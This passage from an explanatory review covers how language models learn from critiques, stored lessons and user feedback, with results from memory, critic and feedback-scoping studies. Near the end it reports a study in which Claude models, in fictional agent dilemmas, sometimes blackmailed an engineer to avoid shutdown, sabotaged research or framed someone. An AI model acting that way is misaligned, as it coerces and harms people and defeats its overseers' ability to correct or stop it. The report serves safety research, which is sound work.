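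Reflexion stored a model's comments on its own past attempts. More recent systems collect lessons across many tasks. ReasoningBank, for example, extracts general advice from past attempts and stores it. This advice is close to a critique, since a model has to work out what went right or wrong before writing it.

In *SkillOS*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared ReasoningBank with their own system, in which one model performs tasks and another, the curator, maintains a library of skills. After each task, the curator receives a record of the attempt and a verdict on whether it succeeded. The verdict may be wrong because it comes from the model that performed the task. The curator can then add, revise or delete skills.

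The researchers trained the curator by reinforcement learning on groups of related tasks. The reward gave equal weight to whether the curator's skills helped with later tasks in the group and whether its changes to the library were valid, and much less weight to good content and brevity. The training therefore takes later usefulness into account, as Minton thought people should when judging rules.

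The tasks included household chores in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop, and a set of mathematics and science questions. The table gives success rates, or accuracy for the questions:

| Task and model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Untrained curator | Trained curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 55.7% | 53.1% | 61.2% |
| ALFWorld, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% | 71.4% | 70.7% | 80.2% |
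| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-32B | 12.2% | 11.2% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| Questions, Qwen3-8B | 69.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 73.8% |
| Questions, Qwen3-32B | 74.0% | 74.9% | 74.7% | 79.7% |

ReasoningBank clearly helped with household tasks but made little difference on the questions, and it slightly lowered Qwen3-32B's success in WebShop. The trained curator did best in every row. In ALFWorld, it also cut Qwen3-8B's average number of steps from 21.1 to 18.9, but this count leaves out the curator's own work after each task.

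A stronger model did not always write more useful lessons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the curator for Qwen3-8B, the success rate in ALFWorld was only 50.7%, lower than with the small untrained curator. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the skills Gemini wrote did not suit the weaker model.

### Stored lessons compared with plain records

These experiments compared lessons with having no memory. A developer could instead save the records of past work unchanged and have the model look up the most similar ones. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) used this simple method as the baseline for testing 11 memory systems that summarize or reorganize past conversations. Across three models and three sets of questions, the memory system scored lower than a two-round search of the original record in 90 of the 99 comparisons.

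Some memory systems score below plain search, a loss that has been called the "memory tax". Some left out facts when they summarized a conversation, and others kept the facts but made them harder to find. Such a system can still be much better than no memory. Most of what these systems store is information about people and events rather than critiques.

In a separate, more relevant test, He and colleagues compared ReasoningBank and three other methods that use lessons from past tasks with an agent that looked up complete records of similar tasks. Distilled lessons could do better on web tasks, but several methods did worse than plain records on tasks that involved using tools. Francis and Ram had favoured retrieving past cases over testing a growing set of rules, but with language models the better choice seems to depend on the task.

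Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured the cost of memory in money. Their agents carried out customer support, IT and personal assistant tasks in 23,440 scored episodes. Some tasks required a fact from an earlier episode, such as an agreed refund. Without memory, the agents failed all of these tasks in the main experiments. With memory, they completed 55% to 100% of the simplest ones. But the agents completed 83% to 100% of the tasks that didn't depend on earlier facts even without memory, so most of the extra money spent on memory for those tasks was wasted.

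In the simplest customer support tasks, an episode cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with a store of extracted facts, and $0.00126 when the agent reread all its past conversations. In each of the three areas, the most economical memory added 2.7 to 3.9 times as much success per dollar as rereading everything.

Mishra and Mishra also tested facts that had changed, such as a revised refund. Searching by similarity could return both the old and the new value, and success ranged from 35% to 70%. A fact store that replaced old values with new ones reached 75% to 100%. Combining the two methods did worse than the fact store alone, because the search brought the old values back.

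The search returned the current value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them (55%). In Minton's formula, a rule saves time whenever it applies, but a stored lesson helps only if the model also acts on it. These memories held facts rather than critiques, so the rate may be different for advice about how to work.

### Does selection explain the difference?

PRODIGY discarded about 80% of its rules, and Minton found that this selection was critical to its success. Selection might also explain why self-written skills hurt performance in SkillsBench but helped in MUSE-Autoskill.

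However, MUSE-Autoskill's extra checks can't explain the whole difference. Codex, running GPT-5.5 in both studies, lost 11.3 points with skills it wrote before attempting a task but gained 2.7 with skills drawn from its own attempts, even without those checks. The studies used different task sets and scoring methods, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that basing a skill on actual work matters a good deal. Using only usable attempts is itself a form of selection, and neither study separated the effect of that selection from the effect of having tried the task.

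SkillOS gives a cleaner comparison, because the trained and untrained curators began as the same model and could make the same changes. In ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, training the curator added 8.1 points. The trained curator mostly added skills at first and revised them more often later, but it rarely deleted any, whereas PRODIGY discarded most of its rules. Its revisions are closer to how PRODIGY simplified rules than to how it filtered them. Removing the brevity reward from training lowered success by only 1.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

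None of these studies used a direct equivalent of PRODIGY's filter, which would track how much each lesson helps and harms and remove those with negative utility. The EvoSkill system that Lin and colleagues describe comes close. It keeps a new skill only if the skill improves results on a separate set of tasks, much as COMPOSER put new rules on probation.

Agents also have to choose which skills to open. In SkillsBench, people chose suitable skills for each task. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, argue that the SkillsBench results are an upper limit on how much skills help, because agents in ordinary use have to choose from a library in which most skills are irrelevant. Their benchmark will compare agents with no skills, agents with hand-picked skills, and agents that choose their own. The gap between the last two will measure how much of the benefit agents lose when they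 have to find the right skills themselves. Dong, Wei and colleagues have published the design and four tasks, but no results yet.

### Lessons trained into weights

Training a lesson into the weights, for example by self-distillation, removes the cost of finding and reading it. In place of a cost on every task, the developer pays for training once, and the change in weights may make the model worse at other things. If both methods work equally well when the lesson applies, the net benefit over n tasks is:

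```
kept as text:          n × (s × f − r)
trained into weights:  n × (s × f − h) − T
```

The saving when the lesson applies is s, the fraction of tasks where it applies is f, and the cost of reading the lesson is r. T is the cost of training, and h is the average loss per task from damage to the model's other abilities. Minton's formula needed no term like h, because adding a rule to PRODIGY left its other knowledge unchanged.

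Keeping a lesson as text takes less computation than training on it if the model will seldom need the lesson. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading one, so training on 2 million tokens of critiques and attempts takes as much as reading a 500-token lesson about 12,000 times. If that training teaches 100 lessons, it is equivalent to about 120 readings of each. Producing the attempts and critiques adds to the computation that training requires.

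Training a model to manage lessons also takes a lot of computation. Ouyang and colleagues used 16 high-end processors for about three days to train the ALFWorld curator and five days to train the WebShop one. They could then use the trained curator with other models without retraining it, which spreads that computation over more tasks.

Damage to other abilities is harder to predict. Researchers use "interference" for cases where learning one thing disrupts another, and "forgetting" for cases where a model loses an ability it had. Two of the critique-training experiments described earlier measured such side effects, and both found some. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' Llama model got better at general reasoning but much worse at following precise instructions. Zeng and colleagues' second round of self-critique slightly improved performance on shopping tasks but reduced it on customer service.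 The Llama model was trained only to write critiques, so other methods may do less damage. But a developer who tests only the skill that the critiques address would miss such a loss.

Lessons kept as text are also easier to correct. When a shop changes its refund policy, someone can edit the stored lesson and check that the old version is gone. A model that has learned the old policy needs further training, which takes more compute and may disturb what the model has learned since.

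## What happens when the critic is wrong?

A developer can edit a bad lesson or train it away, but first has to find out that it is bad. The critic's knowledge takes the place of EBL's domain theory, but nobody can check that knowledge line by line for false statements, so researchers have to judge it by the critiques the critic writes.

The faults that EBL researchers found in domain theories all have counterparts in critics. In the coat problem, where the right price is $54, they would look like this:

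| Fault in a domain theory | Fault in a critic | In the coat problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Misses a real error | The critic approves $52 |
| Incorrect | Invents an error | The critic objects to $54 |
| Intractable | Can't check the work with the computation it has | The price comes from a long billing program that the critic can't follow |
| Inconsistent | Contradicts itself or another critic | One critic approves $54 and another approves $52 |

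### Missed and invented errors

Critics miss errors even when they have the correct solution to compare with. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage near a real error in at most 67% of the wrong solutions that Maniparambil and colleagues gave it. Critics also invent errors. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, 19% to 27% of the errors that a teacher model listed were not real.

In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues reviewed work from 2022 and 2023 and reported that several studies had improved answers by having a model give itself feedback. In late 2023, Huang and colleagues tested this on reasoning problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Without outside feedback, the models generally did no better after revising their answers, and often did worse. Some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answers to decide when to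 stop revising.

Those models had no special training in criticizing solutions. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, tested what such training changes. One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, answered the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and got seven right. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, then criticized and corrected each answer. The percentages they reported correspond to these counts:

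| Training of the critic | Wrong answers corrected (of 23) | Right answers spoiled (of 7) | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 20.0% |
| Its own critiques | 4 | 1 | 33.3% |
| A stronger model's critiques | 6 | 1 | 40.0% |
| Its own critiques, then reinforcement learning | 9 | 1 | 50.0% |

The score before correction was 23.3%, so the untrained critic lowered it by one problem, which is too small a difference to show that its advice was harmful overall. But it clearly failed to correct mistakes, since 22 of 23 wrong answers stayed wrong. The critic was working on another model's answers instead of its own, so this was not a direct repeat of the 2023 test.

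The critic apparently had trouble using its knowledge once someone else's wrong solution was in its context, like the teacher in *Recovering Reliable Supervision* that continued from a student's mistake. Lack of knowledge was not the main cause, since the same model solved 55.6% of AIME 2024 on average when it started from the problem alone. By contrast, an EBL program with an incomplete theory lacked the rule it needed.

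The researchers had the critic solve other problems and criticize its own solutions. They kept a critique for training only if it reached the known right answer, by correcting a wrong solution or confirming a right one. In the reinforcement learning stage, GPT-4o also scored the model's reflections from 0 to 10, with a maximum of 2 for any reflection that objected to a correct step or approved a wrong one.

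Learning to correct solutions also helped the model solve problems, but the effect was smaller. After training on its own critiques, the model solved 60.2% of AIME 2024 by itself, compared with 57.9% after training on its own correct solutions. Training on the stronger model's critiques made it better at correcting solutions, but its solving score was the same 60.2%. The GPT-4o critiques from *Critique Fine-Tuning* lowered that score to 44.8%. Wang, Song and colleagues attributed the drop to the critiques' short reasoning, which did not suit a model that normally writes long solutions, so a critique can hurt performance even when it is correct.

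Before training, only 26% of the words that tend to mark a reflection, such as "Wait", appeared in solutions that ended in the right answer. But harder problems probably lead to both more reflection and more wrong answers, so this percentage doesn't show that the reflections were useless. The number of corrected answers is better evidence of whether the reflections helped.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

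A critic can also reach the right verdict for a false reason, as the stacking program did with the light box. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in reward models that criticize two responses and then choose the better one.

In one example, both responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model described both as factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The first was better, but the human critic attributed this to historical errors in the second. Training that rewards only the correct choice would therefore reward a critique that missed the main fault.

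When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique was flawed 26.1% of the time. The rate was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a reward model with 7 billion weights. The researchers measured flaws by having Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each critique with one that a person had written about the same pair of responses. A valid point that the person had not made could count as a flaw, so the true rates may be lower. In mathematics, by contrast, the models almost never reached a right answer through invalid reasoning.

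A lucky guess is more likely to be rewarded when there are few possible answers. Suppose a critic has to choose the better response in each of 100 pairs. It finds the real difference between the responses in 40 pairs and guesses in the other 60, getting about 30 of those right. If training rewards every correct choice, about 30 of the 70 rewarded critiques, or 43%, are unsound. In a mathematics problem with thousands of possible answers, a guess would almost never earn a reward.

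Reward models trained in this way tended to write critiques from a template. They used general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", or picked on minor points and missed the main fault. Wang, Wang and colleagues added a reward for agreeing with human critiques:

```
reward = −1       if the output has the wrong format
          0       if the choice is wrong
          1       if only the choice is right
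          1 + λ   if the choice is right and the critique
                  makes mostly the same main points as a person's
```

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts. Most collections of paired responses include no human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict this reward for the remaining pairs. They had to keep updating it during training because its accuracy otherwise fell as the critic's writing changed.

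The new critiques were more varied, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 after training on choices alone. They were also more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using only the critiques, it solved 87.2% of a set of programming tasks with the new ones and 82.3% with the others. In mathematics, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. The choices themselves improved less. Across seven tests, the 7-billion-weight model averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for the same training without the critique reward. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.)

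Having a model check critiques without human ones for reference would be cheaper. The researchers tried this on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly and GPT-5-mini 49%. When the models could compare the main points with those of a human critique, their accuracy rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small, but it suggests that judging a critique without this help is about as error-prone as writing one.

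*EnGRICH* separates missed points from false ones. It trains one model to list the key points that a good critique of a particular pair should make, and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The critique's score is:

```
score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)
```

Here m is the number of points the critique matches, u the number it omits and e the number it gets wrong. A critique that matches three of five points and omits the other two scores 0.75. If it gets those two wrong instead, it scores 0.6, so an error lowers the score more than an omission. However, the formula does not penalize an invented objection that matches none of the listed points.

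The models that make and mark the lists learned from 12,000 pairs with human critiques. The critic trained on those pairs plus another 48,000 labelled only with the correct choice. If the critic chooses wrongly in every attempt at a pair, it gets one of those attempts back with the marked list, but isn't told which response is better. It then has to reach the right choice through better reasons instead of just switching its answer. The method beat both training on choices alone and the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues on seven tests with each of two models.

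### Filtering a weak critic's advice

Developers can also leave a faulty critic as it is and discard its bad critiques. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* calls its version on-policy critique distillation, where "on-policy" means that the model learns from its own current attempts. The method has seven steps:

1. A strong model answers each problem eight times.
2. A weaker model criticizes each answer.
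3. The strong model revises each answer with the critique in its context.
4. An outcome filter discards the critique if the revised answer is wrong.
5. A relevance filter discards it if it is not relevant and useful as guidance for the revision.
6. The strong model learns from the remaining critiques by self-distillation on its original answers.
7. The updated model answers the problems again, and the weak model criticizes its new mistakes.

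The relevance filter is needed because a useless critique can pass the outcome filter. In the experiment on science questions, the strong model answered about 38% of questions correctly before training, so a critique that had no effect would pass the outcome filter in roughly 38% of cases.

The researchers first tested whether critiques from a weaker model help without any training. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 40.0% of 60 competition problems, but its critiques raised the larger Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of just two problems. On the instruction-following test IFEval, critiques from a small Phi-4 model raised a larger one's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. Some of this gain may come from having a second try, because the researchers did not test the larger model revising its answers without a critique.

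They also tested misleading critiques on difficult science questions, giving the larger Phi-4 model 16 tries at each. At least one try was right on 83.8% of the questions without critiques and on 90.4% with them. Then, for each question, they looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and used it for all 16 tries. The result fell to 83.3%, about the same as without critiques.

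Training with both filters worked better for following instructions than for science. The larger Phi-4 model's IFEval score rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. In science, Qwen3-4B learned from 129 questions and was tested on 121 others. Its score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell to 39.3% after ten. The researchers found the peak by checking the same 121 questions during training, so 42.7% is probably higher than a developer could expect.

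The method is meant for supervising models whose work is too hard for the supervisor to judge, but the outcome filter can only be used when someone can check whether the revised answer is correct. Otherwise, only the relevance filter remains, and it requires judging the critiques themselves. Suppose 60% of a critic's advice is good and the filter judges both good and bad advice correctly 73% of the time, which was Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the 49 labelled critiques. Then 80% of the advice that passes is good. With GPT-5-mini's 49% accuracy, the share would be about 59%, so the filter would not help.

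### When experts disagree

Research proposals are hard to judge because finding out which of two is better could take months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark has 92 pairs in which a researcher confidently scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

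The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. All the other models scored too close to 50% to rule out chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the ranking of the models means little.

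Intractability doesn't seem to explain the critics' difficulty here, because if it did, more reasoning should help. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but it was the only model to improve in both versions of the test. The other models may lack the relevant knowledge, or the researchers' preferences may depend on something that isn't in the proposals.

The researchers also disagreed with one another. At first, researchers who had judged the same proposals had matching preferences only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After they discussed their scores in pairs and revised them, their agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49% across all preferences, but rose to 68% for those held with strong confidence. Discussion therefore did not produce general agreement, but it helped identify a smaller set of judgments that other researchers tended to share.

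Some disagreements had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. Others were about whether a technique would work. Rajamoney and DeJong had found something similar in domain theories, where a contradiction could come from a missing fact rather than a false one. Telling a researcher what the proposal says can settle a misreading, but a disagreement about whether a technique would work needs an experiment.

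A single model can also give inconsistent judgments. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, a model's stated probability that one was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. They removed this effect from the score by averaging over both orders, but it remains in a critique that a developer collects in only one order.

The time limits may have lowered the scores of both people and models. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and noted that the models apparently could not search the web. The benchmark therefore shows how well each judges quickly rather than after careful study.

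Models do much better when they can work from experimental results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same eight AI research problems, with a separate AI agent to write the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores using less than half as much computation for experiments. Anthropic has also built AI agents that look for ways to correct one kind of unwanted behaviour at a time in other models, and it uses benchmarks instead of human judgment to decide whether a fix works. Sherburn's tasks differ from judging proposals in many ways, so feedback from experiments is only one possible reason for the better results.

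Later research can provide a check on proposals. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but did much worse on concrete approaches. But a proposal can be good even if nobody has pursued it, so this comparison measures how well models predict researchers' choices more than how well they judge quality.

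Conflicting feedback is also a problem during training, because a model can't follow both sides. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split users' comments into separate points and excluded any that were ambiguous or conflicted with the original task. This keeps the model from learning from some unreliable feedback. But the model does this sorting itself before its own training, and the method provides no way to decide which of two reasonable critics is right.

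### Is critique training less brittle than EBL?

Training on critiques tolerates scattered errors better than EBL did. An EBL program applied a false rule wherever the rule's conditions held, and every proof that used the rule contained the mistake. A model trained on thousands of critiques depends less on any one of them. If one critique wrongly objects to a multiplication and another to a correct subtraction, training doesn't reinforce either mistake much. The model may also know enough to ignore bad advice when it revises an answer.

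This protection is weaker if the critic makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a critic is right about everything except coupons, which it always takes off the original price. If only 2% of the training problems involve coupons, 98% of its critiques are sound, but the model is trained on the same error in every coupon problem. The model's average score might rise while it gets worse at coupons. This is a particular risk with self-critique, because the critic and the student are the same model and make the same mistake.

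An outcome filter would catch the coupon error, since the revised prices would be wrong, but it would miss a false reason that gives the right price on every training problem. Suppose the critic says that the larger discount always comes first. If the training problems use only percentage discounts, the order makes no difference, so every answer passes. But if a later problem takes $10 and then 20% off an $80 coat, the right price is $56, and a model that takes the 20% off first gets $54.

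The remedy is again to combine theory with data, as the hybrid programs of the 1990s did, but the data can now be used either to filter the critic's lessons or to train the critic itself. A filter tests each lesson and leaves the critic unchanged, much as COMPOSER tested rules before adopting them. Training the critic on human judgments changes the source of the lessons, which is closer to how EITHER repaired its theory. Filtering is simpler, but if the critic is usually wrong about a topic, few usable critiques on that topic will remain. Retraining the critic could fix that, if people can supply reliable judgments.

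Human critiques can also expose a bad reason behind a right conclusion, whereas the labelled examples used by EITHER and KBANN showed only whether the conclusion was right. The work on reward models shows that this problem is common when there are only two choices.

Labels without reasons may not be enough. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' preferences, some models' scores improved and others' did not. The models' written justifications often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like. A critic trained on such labels could learn to predict one person's taste without getting better at judging research.

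The evidence therefore supports critique training most strongly in fields where someone can check the result, such as mathematics and programming. None of these experiments gave a critic one consistent false belief and measured how far it spread to the student. Towell and Shavlik did something similar when they deliberately damaged KBANN's theory. Repeating their test with a critic, with and without an outcome filter, would show how much the student's own knowledge protects it.

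## Do models apply a critique where it does not fit?

A critique can be right about one piece of work and still make a model worse at other work. Suppose a user tells a model, "Be briefer in emails to my boss." An email asking the boss for a day off is in scope, meaning the feedback should change how the model writes it, while a birthday letter to a friend is out of scope and should stay the same. The model has overgeneralized if it shortens the letter too, and has learned too narrowly if it shortens only emails about days off.

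A reason can change which cases are in scope. Suppose the user adds that the boss reads messages on her phone between meetings:

| Request | Fits the words of the feedback | Fits the reason |
|---|---|---|
| An email asking the boss for a day off | Yes | Yes |
| A text message to the boss | No | Yes |
| An email with the full contract terms, which the boss wants to study at her desk | Yes | No |
| A birthday letter to a friend | No | No |

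A model that follows the reason behind the feedback shortens the text message, a new case where the feedback applies, and leaves the contract terms complete because the feedback doesn't apply there.

### Conditions that critics leave out

The feedback about emails at least states where it applies, but a critique of a single output often doesn't. Someone looking at one long email may write only "This is too long", because the reader and the purpose are obvious from the case. Soar's chunks had a similar gap when they left out the condition that no numbers remained to compare. With a critique, there is no proof to recover the missing conditions from. A critic who tried to list every exception would run into the qualification problem that DeJong described for the rule that birds fly.

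People also find it hard to put their reasons into words. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, reports that participants often left out details a model would need, and that one found it hard to explain why a response was wrong.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li and colleagues measured how much of users' feedback is suitable as a general lesson. A model split each comment into separate points and sorted them by their relation to the original request. A point is a correction if every fully valid answer must satisfy it. It is an optional refinement, such as a request for a kitchen analogy, if only some valid answers satisfy it. The remaining points give no reliable direction.

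Across two models and two collections of feedback, 18% to 24% of the points were corrections, and 43% to 52% were optional refinements. A developer who trained on every point as a general rule would therefore teach many preferences that suit only some answers. However, these percentages depend on the model's own sorting of the points.

The sorting also depends on the request. "Keep it under 100 words" is a correction if the user had already set that limit, and otherwise a preference. When Li and colleagues hid the original request during sorting, the trained model did worse on all three of their main tests.

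*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) names a related mistake, "False Universality," in its instructions to people checking an AI evaluator. The evaluator makes this mistake when it treats a personal request, such as a preference for bullet points, as a fault in the answer.

Experiments with simulated users may make the problem look easier than it is. Li and colleagues had another model judge whether feedback was relevant, specific, useful for diagnosis and possible to act on. Feedback that met all four criteria was available for 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks from real conversations. Adjusting for differences between the tasks hardly changed the gap.

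### How far feedback spills over

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) provided an early direct measurement of overgeneralization. The researchers wrote half of its 100 pieces of feedback, and GPT-4 wrote the other half. Each piece was meant to apply only in certain situations. For example, one was to answer specific Python questions with only code. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" was in scope, and a question about when the Haitian revolution began was out of scope.

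The researchers also used near-scope requests, which resemble the in-scope ones but don't call for any change. One example was the question of whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. A model that reacts to the word "Python" would wrongly answer it with code.

They gave each piece of feedback to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, either in its context or through training, and compared its new answers with its original ones. A fixed rule or GPT-4 scored each pair from −1 to 1, where 1 meant that the new answer followed the feedback much better. For in-scope requests, the researchers averaged these scores. For the other requests, they averaged the size of the change and ignored its direction, so the ideal score was 0. The overall score combines the two:

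```
overall = (in-scope score + 1 − out-of-scope score) / 2
```

The out-of-scope column below includes near-scope requests:

| Method | In-scope (higher is better) | Out-of-scope (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the context | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the context, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revised in-scope answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
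| The same, plus unchanged answers to other requests | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| Preference training on in-scope answers | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| C3PO, the researchers' own method | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

Putting the feedback in the context had the largest effect where the feedback applied, but it also had a large effect elsewhere, even though the prompt told the model to use the feedback only when it applied. Having the model first reason about whether the feedback applied cut the unwanted effect by about half, but it also cut the score where the feedback did apply by 40%. The model had become more reluctant to use the feedback rather than better at telling when it applied.

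Ordinary fine-tuning on revised answers affected out-of-scope requests less than putting the feedback in the context did, but it also had less effect on in-scope requests. The training data contained only cases where the feedback applied, so the model had no examples of when to ignore it.

### Teaching the model where to stop

C3PO, short for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization, adds the missing cases. It works as follows:

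1. GPT-4 reads the feedback and lists categories of request where it could apply.
2. GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope requests for each category, and the researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset.
3. The model answers all the requests without the feedback.
4. The model revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
5. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers on in-scope requests and to keep its original answers on the rest.

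The training loss has one term for each kind of request:

```
loss = DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ × SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ × SFT(near-scope)

DPO = −log σ( β × [ log(π(revised) / π₀(revised))
                  − log(π(original) / π₀(original)) ] )
SFT = −log π(original)
```

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. DPO is direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning.

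Both ratios in the DPO term start at 1, so the term starts at about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, the term falls to about 0.626 with the researchers' β of 0.1. The two SFT terms have the opposite effect on other requests, because they rise when the model becomes less likely to give its original answers.

C3PO reduced the out-of-scope score by about 70% compared with putting the feedback in the context, from 0.503 to 0.150. It reduced the in-scope score much less, from 0.677 to 0.563. Without its two SFT terms, C3PO is the preference training in the table, which had the worst spillover, so the examples of where not to apply the feedback were essential.

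Strengthening the constraint by raising λ₂ above 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much less on in-scope requests and barely reduced the spillover. A stricter constraint, which preserved the probabilities of all possible next words instead of just those of the original answers, also made the model follow the feedback less.

Stephan and colleagues then tested whether a model could follow two pieces of feedback at once. They trained the model on each piece separately and added the two weight changes together. Across ten pairs, the model followed the feedback almost as well as before, and the spillover did not grow. However, a model in regular use would receive far more than two pieces of feedback.

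C3PO's out-of-scope requests effectively serve the same purpose as the non-cups that EITHER used to find overly general rules. But EITHER had reliable labels, whereas C3PO relies on GPT-4 to decide which requests are in scope. GPT-4 could usually tell from the feedback, which specified when it applied. If a critique were only "This is too long", GPT-4 would have to guess when it applied, and training would teach the model that guess.

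The out-of-scope score counts every change, so some of it may come from ordinary variation in the answers or in GPT-4's scoring. The test requests also came from the same categories as the training requests, so C3PO may be less accurate at separating requests where a critique applies from those where it doesn't in categories that GPT-4 didn't generate.

### Lessons with conditions in newer systems

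Li and colleagues addressed a harder version of the problem, in which feedback comes from ordinary conversations and nobody has stated where it applies. Their system trains two small sets of added weights, called the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns corrections by self-distillation, so they become part of the model's normal behaviour. The Specialist learns from optional refinements. It reads each new request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or recommends a change.

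They removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. The model was Ministral3-14B. Besides the instruction-following test IFEval, they used MemoryBench, which measures learning from past feedback, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the quality of answers:

| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.22 | 69.71 | 66.35 |
| Refinements trained into normal behaviour | 51.05 | 67.62 | 64.61 |
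| Refinements discarded | 51.42 | 67.28 | 64.27 |
| No examples of leaving an answer alone | 50.86 | 57.63 | 64.06 |

Treating the refinements as general rules worked about as well as discarding them. They helped only when the system could decide case by case whether to apply them.

Removing the examples of leaving an answer alone lowered the IFEval score by 12 points. The reported gains imply that the untrained model scored about 65.9, about eight points more than this version. Li and colleagues suggest that the Specialist changed answers that already met the instructions. In the full system, it changed 13% of answers on IFEval and none on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

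These results, which come from a newer model and feedback from real conversations, support C3PO's main lesson that a model needs examples of when not to apply what it has learned. They also go beyond C3PO, which started from a rule with a stated condition. But the tests measure the overall quality of answers, not how much feedback changes answers it shouldn't affect, so they don't update the 2024 figures. Those figures come from an old model with 7 billion weights, and current models may follow a stated condition more reliably.

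Applying a critique beyond its original case is often right. *Verb-ICL* (2026) put feedback on individual mistakes into a model's context for tasks such as extracting structured information from text. Only a small fraction of the feedback led the model to correct the mistake it was about. Yet using all the feedback beat using only that fraction in 10 of 12 settings, which suggests that comments on single mistakes also taught conventions of the whole task, though some of the benefit may come from having more feedback. Every input in such a task follows the same conventions, so there was less risk of applying a comment in the wrong place.

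### Learning too narrowly

Models can also fail to apply a lesson to new cases where it does fit. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested this with preferences that users had expressed earlier in a conversation. The models did worse on new requests that called for a different preference based on the same reasons than on requests covered by the original preference. With a reminder, several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did better on the new requests than they had on those covered by the original preference without a reminder, so they could make the inference but often didn't make it unprompted.

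Putting a preference into words may help a model apply it in new situations. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether agents that inferred a preference from demonstrations could apply it in a different room with different objects. Both models kept most of their ability in the new room. GPT-5.5's score, based on text descriptions, fell from 86.9 to 78.0, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 86.4 to 76.5.

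Narrow learning is more serious when developers are trying to change a model's conduct in general. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes acted badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in these tests the model acted as an agent with tools. The researchers concluded that the good conduct it learned in chats had not carried over well enough. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI was not called Claude.

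They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to the tests, using only transcripts in which the model had acted properly. Then they generated new transcripts with added instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. In a third dataset, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The rates below are averages over three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

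| Training data | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
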